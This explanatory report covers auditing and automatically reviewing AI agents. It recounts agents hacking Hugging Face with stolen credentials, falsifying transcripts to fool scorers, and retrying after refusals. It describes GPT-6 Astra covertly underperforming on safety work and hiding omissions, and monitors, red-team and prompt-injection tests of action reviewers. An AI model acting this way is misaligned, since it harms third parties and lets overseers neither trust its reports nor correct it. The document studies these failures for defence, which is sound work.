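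The agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had worked out how to compute the flags within hours, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI had no such check.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person would need about a century of full-time reading to finish them. Greenblatt wrote on X that the volume of material made it "impossible to understand what was happening, especially in aggregate,"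 without relying heavily on AI tools. The report makes the slightly narrower claim that the inquiry would have been infeasible without AI in the time available.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Further copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, searched the surrounding transcripts and wrote up conclusions, producing well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

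The three investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had usually picked these passages, but the investigators also read some at random. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers and tried to check the most important claims by hand, asking the analysis agents to set out arguments and evidence clearly enough to follow. There were still more summaries than the investigators could read. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from two sweeps on how the agents organised themselves, or from the final sweep on how agents evaded automatic security checks.

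### What the analysis agents missed

Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Others were errors of judgment. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board". Semafor compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view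 of whichever agent it was reading about, so their own account of the attackers may be too favorable.

The largest gap came from the collection of records. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete the set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the origin of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

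Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set account for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a share just under 95 percent, so the evidence doesn't quite support "well over". But the set had clearly grown from a minority of the activity to nearly all of it, and this changed the investigators' account of what had happened. Greenblatt reports that they learned only on the third visit that a single agent had organised much of the cheating research and that agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts.

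Some agents falsified transcripts by appearing to run one command while secretly running another. The investigators' first sweep for deception missed this. They found it while following up on that sweep's results, then wrote a new sweep for tampering, which led them to 96 affected transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Even the new sweep missed a case they already knew about, involving the agent that had founded the message board. The falsifications they saw were small tests and easy to spot, such as a command that output "SPOOFTEST" when it should have output "REAL".

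### How much the verdict can bear

The investigators call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. Their positive findings are stronger than their negative ones, because anyone with access can open a transcript and see that an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, while the negative findings depend on how thorough the search was. The investigators saw only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people rather than automatic checks. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. They add that they may have missed stronger cases of deception in their sweeps, especially if there were only a few.

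The choice of auditor is also open to criticism, because GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the attacking agents and so was examining copies of itself along with the others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt that they would have detected any. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the arrangement unacceptable if models do collude, and one asked whether the investigators had been free to use another company's model. Greenblatt replies in effect that there was no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, and lists this among the favourable conditions that may not last. The known errors look more like carelessness and misplaced sympathy than sabotage, though sympathy for the agents under investigation can do much the same damage to people relying on the audit.

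The same readers also raise objections about the human side of the audit. OpenAI set the dates, could redact non-public information, and will decide whether to invite outsiders next time. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, a person is less free to reach a verdict when the audited company selects the evidence.

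Greenblatt also points out that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, yet the audit was still hard. One reason is that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once, so it too had to rely on summaries from other agents. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of such investigations is growing faster than the help that better models provide.

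### Models with a planted flaw

Nobody knows the full truth about a real incident, so nobody can measure how much of it an investigation found. Researchers therefore also test auditors on models they have deliberately given a flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model began to do whatever it had learned that reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

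Four teams of researchers, who did not know what the flaw was, then had up to three days to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, using both searches of the data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. With so few teams, this is weak evidence about any one technique, but it suggests that access matters a great deal.

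Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single investigating agent identified the flaw in about 13 percent of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. A different agent, which held hundreds of short conversations with a model, exposed seven of ten planted behaviours.

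When an auditor catches only 42 percent of flawed models, a clean report is very weak evidence that a model is sound, though a positive report is still useful. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw and the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance that the model is flawed only from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

*AuditBench* (2026), a successor to these experiments, widens the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An investigating agent tries to identify the behaviour using various sets of tools. Some tools that revealed a lot when tested separately did not help the agent, which either used them badly or drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. Any measured catch rate therefore applies only to the kind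 of flaw that was planted, and real flaws may be harder to find. An auditor in an auditing game also usually knows that there is something to look for.

### Code review

Software companies use the same arrangement every day on a much smaller scale. A programmer, or increasingly a coding agent, opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. An AI reviewer reads it and comments on possible bugs. A person then decides whether to revise the change and whether to merge it into the program.

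*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Pull request authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 percent for code written by people. These figures show that authors took many of the comments seriously, but are only a rough guide to accuracy, since an author can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

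The reviewer deliberately leaves some suspicions out. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a suspected bug is 80 percent likely to be real and would take an hour to repair later. Checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment saves an expected 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake that is 90 percent likely to be right but would save only two minutes comes out at about minus four, so the reviewer should not make it. These time estimates determine which bugs the author never hears about. Trębacz and colleagues accepted catching somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Developers can change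 this balance in their instructions to the reviewer.

When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the rest of the program and run the code. This fits the auditing game, where the team with the least access failed.

The reviewer made no comment on the other 64 percent of the agent's pull requests. The author still decides whether to merge these but has no feedback to judge. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A model might be worse at spotting its own kind of mistake, but the experiment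 covered only bugs that people had already identified, so it is hard to be sure.

### Late alarms and too many alarms

An audit of what agents have already done may come too late to prevent anything, whereas a programmer can reject a change before anyone uses it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, and on June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI opened a security investigation on July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. It replaced the store on July 6, which erased the messages on the old board, and restarted the experiments on July 7. Agents were communicating again by the afternoon of July 8. They attacked Hugging Face until the company shut them out on July 13.

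OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outage had drawn attention to a security hole, which OpenAI closed, but it took much longer to understand what the agents were doing through the store. Replacing the store also removed evidence. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6 and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

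The Indian Express reports that since September 23 OpenAI has disclosed more cases of unauthorised access by its agents, including to Australian and US government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations of possible activity. It is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. On Australia's Medicare website, an agent asked to summarise public data on medical spending was refused access and tried another route. Chetan Arora, a software and security researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper that a refusal followed by a second attempt should have raised an alarm. A person could then have acted at the time, rather than OpenAI sending a notification letter months later.

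People still have to respond to faster alarms. OpenAI now gives teams 30 minutes to establish that a flag is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The rule covers training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. The rule is sensible because an employee who is too busy to reach a conclusion is expected to pause the agent, not let it continue. But every false alarm then takes up staff time or halts an experiment, so teams have a reason to clear flags quickly.

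People who respond to alerts face the same problem as the investigators, but have less time. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an employee responsible for alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents. The tasks are long, so the employee reads a summary of summaries, and each model in the chain may describe the agent's behaviour a little too favourably. Some behaviour, such as coordination among agents, may also look harmless in each transcript viewed alone. An employee who clears such an alert is formally making the decision, but is basing it only on the models' description of what happened.

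### An auditor that withholds effort

An analysis agent may also do poor work and present it as its best. OpenAI reported something close to this on November 4, 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

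To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Only names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

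OpenAI then removed groups of sessions to see which of them accounted for the gap.

| Sessions left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without those whose reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without those whose reasoning shows any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

So a monitor that looked for stated decisions to hold back would have missed most of the effect. The last row suggests that ethical doubt is linked to the effect, but it does not prove that doubt is the cause, because the sessions with doubts may differ in other ways. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that the model is too cautious about work that resembles something dangerous.

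OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of Astra. In 0.25 percent of safety and alignment requests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. These figures count only the cases in which the model wrote the decision down. In one case from the IT之家 report, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

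The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders in that stage scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the increase. It found no evidence that Astra was pursuing a strategy, such as hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research. Neel Nanda, whom thezvi quotes, responds that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

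The experiment tested Astra on programming tasks, so it does not show how well the model would read transcripts of other agents. It also does not cast doubt on the Hugging Face investigation, which used Sol. But searching records for deception and hacking involves the same kind of material that seemed to make Astra hesitate, and a low-effort search that finds nothing looks the same as a thorough search of clean records. Reading the auditor's reasoning may not reveal whether the search was thorough. OpenAI says in its documentation for Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instruct them to, and that developers also need other auditing techniques.

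### Ways to check the auditor

One remedy is to attach the raw evidence to every finding, so that a person can compare it with the summary. Anyone who had read the proposed code change to Hugging Face next to its innocent description could have seen the deception that two analysis agents explained away. The investigators found such checks slow, because short passages from the transcripts made little sense without much context. The evidence must also be genuine. Arora warns of auditors reading records that the audited agents can edit, and about 7 percent of the transcripts had been falsified in places. Wijk and colleagues reported only that at least 20 percent of agents expressed clear interest in tampering, with the stated aim of fooling the automatic scorer. The Indian Express goes further, saying that one in five agents tried to tamper with their records to hide what they had done.

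Evidence attached to an auditor's findings does not help a human judge notice what the auditor left out. Sloan observes in *Digital pantograph* that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it is given, while a person who reads them also thinks of new questions. This is a good reason for investigators to read some records that no AI system selected. They can read only a small share of the records this way, but they may notice a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to search for.

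A second auditor can find what the first one missed if it fails in different places. In the auditing game, pooling many runs of one agent tripled the success rate, so many of its failures must have been due to luck or to where it happened to look. Repetition helps less against a shared bias, as the second opinion on the malicious code change showed. To counter such a bias, investigators need a different model, preferably from a different developer. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, partly because, Anthropic said, no single team can think of every useful test. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least to review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

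Investigators can also test the whole pipeline by inserting, say, 50 invented acts of sabotage into the transcripts and counting how many reach the final summary. This gives a catch rate for all the steps after collection, which rereading the summaries cannot provide. The 100 randomly chosen messages tested the collection itself in a similar way. Each message was known to exist, so each failure to find its author pointed to a missing transcript. The result led OpenAI to hand over the rest of the transcripts.

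Planted cases work only if the auditor cannot tell them from real ones, because a model that recognises a test may try harder. With OpenAI's paired tasks, an investigator can look for reluctance without knowing the right answers. The investigator could give an auditing model the same transcripts twice, described once as the records of a dangerous agent and once as routine logs, and compare the reports. A large difference would show that the framing affects the model's work. If both reports were equally poor, the comparison would not detect the problem, so the investigator would still need some cases with known answers.

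## Automatic reviewers that approve or block an AI agent's actions

Auditors report on what an agent has done, while automatic reviewers decide whether its next action may run. Two coding agents have made such reviewers common. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path between constant approvals and no approvals. OpenAI added a reviewer called Auto-review to its agent, Codex, in April. By late November, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*.

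### Approval fatigue

Before these two reviewers took over, users had to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" all day and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March, users were accepting 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

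A 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. The figure for plans suggests that people do engage with larger questions, although they may reject a plan because they don't want it rather than because it is dangerous.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule, often a very broad one, that approves certain commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that frequent prompts harm security because they push people towards broad rules,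 full access or approvals they don't understand. For many users, then, the alternative to an automatic reviewer was little or no review, rather than careful review by a person.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, commands can change files in the project folder and read most files elsewhere on the machine, but have no network access. The agent must ask before it does anything beyond these limits, such as visiting a new website or editing a file in another folder, and Auto-review handles only these requests.

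Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with 10,000 actions from a deployment inside OpenAI.

| What happens to the action | Actions | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside the sandbox | 9,280 | Fixed limits |
| The reviewer approves it | 713 | The reviewer |
| The reviewer refuses it, and Codex finds a safer way | 4 | The reviewer |
| The reviewer refuses it, and Codex stops to ask | 3 | The user |

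Auto-review interrupts the user 3 times, compared with the 720 interruptions manual approval would have caused. This is in line with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. The proportions depend on the work and on how tightly an organisation restricts the sandbox.

The illustration does not include a count of harmful actions among the 713 approvals, but we can estimate a rough limit. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of invented test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. If it did as well on real requests, and all 7 refusals were justified, it missed slightly less than one harmful action for every 10,000 actions. That is low for one programmer but could amount to 75 for every million actions. This estimate also excludes any harm done inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not see the agent's actions.

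Claude Code decides which actions to review mainly by their type. Reading files and editing most files in the project need no review, partly because programmers can inspect and reverse edits through version control. In auto mode, narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

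Some decisions still go to a person. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something as important as the user's home folder, it asks the user in the terminal and waits two minutes. If nobody answers, it refuses the command. OpenAI has a similar rule that staff should pause an agent if they cannot clear an alert in time. In both cases, the default is to stop when nobody has reached a decision.

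### What the reviewer reads

The two companies give their reviewers different evidence.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Included | The user's messages, the agent's actions, the project's standing instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant actions and their results, the exact request |
| Left out | The agent's messages and reasoning, the results of its actions | The agent's hidden reasoning |
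| Default reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 5 (as of November 2026) | GPT-5.4 Thinking at low effort (as of April 2026) |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. In debate, by contrast, the judge depends on what the debaters say. Anthropic also withholds results, because web pages and files may contain prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to hijack an agent. A separate program scans incoming material for these and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

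Anthropic tested other combinations. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. When it read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen combination, though, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

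Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing context, using sources that the agent does not write. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. It also checks whether a destination for code is public or private, since an upload that is routine when the destination is private may be a leak when it is public.

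Codex's reviewer reads more and can look up missing facts, although OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that it rarely does. It can therefore see where the job number came from, but it also reads the agent's account of its work. No published experiment compares the two designs on the same actions with the same models, so it is unclear which is better.

When an agent hands work to a second agent, the second receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so everything it does may look authorised. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, each action during the work, and the whole record at the end. If it finds a problem at the end, Claude Code still delivers the result but attaches a warning, so the check now informs another AI system and no longer blocks anything.

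The reviewer is often weaker than the agent, since Sonnet 5 may be checking one of Anthropic's larger models. Reviewing actions is a narrower task than writing the software, but Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and judging what the user had intended.

### How the reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer came with more than twenty rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing other people's checks. The list had grown considerably by November. Codex's policy covers mostly the same categories, and organisations can adapt both.

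Blocking every deletion would make an agent useless, so the reviewer also has to decide what the user authorised. Anthropic's instructions are strict about this. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared copy of a project, the reviewer should block it, because the user may have meant only the branches on one machine. The reviewer should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. To authorise a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers a single use.

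These rules address both steps that led to the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's standard examples of actions to block include searching for credentials the user did not supply and causing irreversible destruction nobody requested. In one of the cases Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

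The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", which means the agent should not upload its changes. This is convenient, but the limit may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule, which does not depend on a model's interpretation.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "block", it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

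| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it more than doubles the misses. Accepting that tradeoff reflects how much interruption Anthropic thinks users will accept, and a company with a fragile production system might reasonably choose differently. The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 30 percent.

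In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, reading too much into something the user had said or approved earlier. The user would know what their original instruction meant, if they stopped to read the approval prompt.

### After a refusal

An agent normally keeps working after a refusal. It receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer method and not to pursue the same result by another route. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases, so a false alarm often means only that the agent has to try again.

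After repeated refusals, control returns to the user. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session and goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Codex ends its current turn, meaning its work on one request, after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

These limits depend on how often the reviewer blocks the agent, not on how dangerous the actions are. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, three independent false alarms in a row would almost never occur, and twenty would take about 5,000 harmless actions. A session that reaches either limit probably involves an agent that keeps trying after being blocked or a reviewer that misinterprets its environment. According to Anthropic, the usual cause is that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems.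 People are therefore called in mostly to correct excessive caution. If the reviewer approves a dangerous action, it doesn't count toward either limit and the user isn't notified.

In March, Anthropic ended a run that reached the limit if there was no user to ask. By November, it had changed this so that Claude continues with the rest of the work without running the blocked action. If the reviewing service returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

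Users can also overrule some refusals. In Codex, they can pick a refused action from a list and approve one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but may refuse again if the organisation's policy does not let users make that decision. In Claude Code, the reviewer should never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In these cases, the people who wrote the policy have more authority than the user.

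### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To justify making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

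The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that they had refused. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

In OpenAI's illustration, 7.2 percent of actions would have required a person's approval, so someone reviewing them manually would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who passed 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

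The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work. A tester loses little if a database in a test environment is deleted, whereas the founder of PocketOS would have had a strong reason to read the prompt. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers somewhat more careful, but it could hardly replace the incentive to protect their own data.

The commands may also have been easy for the reviewer to catch. Anthropic chose them and has not listed them in its article, and a clearly dangerous command unrelated to anything before it is likely to conflict with the user's request. The reviewer's typical weakness is a command that is almost what the user asked for. It caught 83 percent of the 52 real cases from March, not far below 89 percent, although Anthropic had changed both the reviewing model and the rules by August.

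Anthropic ran this study of its own product and announced the results together with a commercial decision that depended on them, which is a reason to want a replication. But the reviewer's catch rate was about 75 percentage points higher than the testers'. Even if people working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54 percent. The reviewer very likely catches far more than people who click through approvals routinely.

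Routine clicking is a low standard for comparison, though, because the testers had no help deciding which of many prompts deserved attention. Anthropic compared a reviewer that acts on its own with unaided people. It did not test the same reviewer marking a command as dangerous, explaining why and leaving the decision to the user. The 6 commands that only people caught don't settle whether a warned person would add anything to the reviewer's verdict.

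At least one product already uses a reviewer that can approve actions but not refuse them. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, reports that GitHub made "assisted" permissions generally available in its coding agent on October 26, 2026. A language model approves actions that are clearly safe, and everything else waits for a person. After a false alarm, the user only has to click to approve the action, and the agent isn't sent looking for another method. A dangerous action still runs without a person seeing it if the model considers it clearly safe.

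Anthropic uses a similar division for changes to Claude Code's own code, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes that pass the automatic checks need no human approval, medium-risk ones need one person, and high-risk ones need two. The classifier therefore largely determines which changes people must approve. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40 percent. Several other checks changed in the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

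### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A rating of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

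This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study but is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for dangerous work on live systems. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share with serious harm will look smaller in auto mode even when the risk is the same. A comparison of similar tasks across all sessions would be more convincing.

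Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer, spending two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that succeeded, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen set, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the original had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. The 7 percent figure applies to attacks designed to find weaknesses, so it is not an estimate of how often the reviewer misses problems in ordinary work.

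A second evaluation concerned prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column suggests that the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, leaving the reviewer almost nothing to catch, although Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks on its agent by more than two thirds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer adds protection than that Anthropic's does, even though Codex remained more vulnerable overall. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

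In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 99.3 percent of the main kinds of injection attack and scored a 96.1 percent catch rate on a difficult monitoring benchmark. The first figure drops to 90.2 percent when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions that staff would allow, but it is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because the case for automatic review rests on the claim that people approve too much.

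### Limits that the makers acknowledge

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found cases in which it could be misled into approving commands, and they do not expect such a system ever to provide certainty. A sandbox provides some certainty because the operating system enforces the same limit however persuasive a request is, but the sandbox cannot tell a sensible exception from a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore advises users to allow sandbox exceptions only for specific, familiar tasks and to use the reviewer for the remaining requests.

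The two reviewers mainly address well-meaning agents that go too far and agents that someone else has hijacked. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model's request may look harmless or its harmful work may never require a request. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary because a reviewer that ignores reasoning can still stop a visibly harmful action, while a monitor that reads reasoning may detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

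Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts in July, so it is no longer safe to assume that an agent will present its work honestly to an automatic check. Anthropic had written in March that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice.

Both companies back up the reviewer with other checks. OpenAI (2026) says its security staff record Codex's prompts, actions and approval decisions. When a company computer raises an alert, an AI system reads these records and reports to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a mistake or something more serious. This check lets people correct the automatic reviewer's decisions, but only after the action has run and only if something raises an alert.

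For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it reported that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. The two statements are compatible because the August results concern typical users, and nobody has published a comparison with careful ones. The advice therefore assumes that the user will read the command. An organisation that follows it should keep such prompts rare enough to get that attention, since even a careful reviewer may be a poor safeguard by the fiftieth routine prompt.

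### Blocking text

AI companies use similar automatic checks on text. A classifier reads a user's request or the model's answer and stops the exchange if, for example, the text would help someone build a weapon. Like a reviewer of commands, it acts before any person sees the case, and its developers have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. False alarms are easier to correct, since a user can rephrase a harmless question that the classifier blocked, but nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions once someone has read them. Anthropic notes that a separate safety check of this kind can also stop Claude Code's reviewer from processing a request, in which case the reviewer gives no verdict and Claude Code blocks the action.

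## AI systems that restrain one another with no human arbiter

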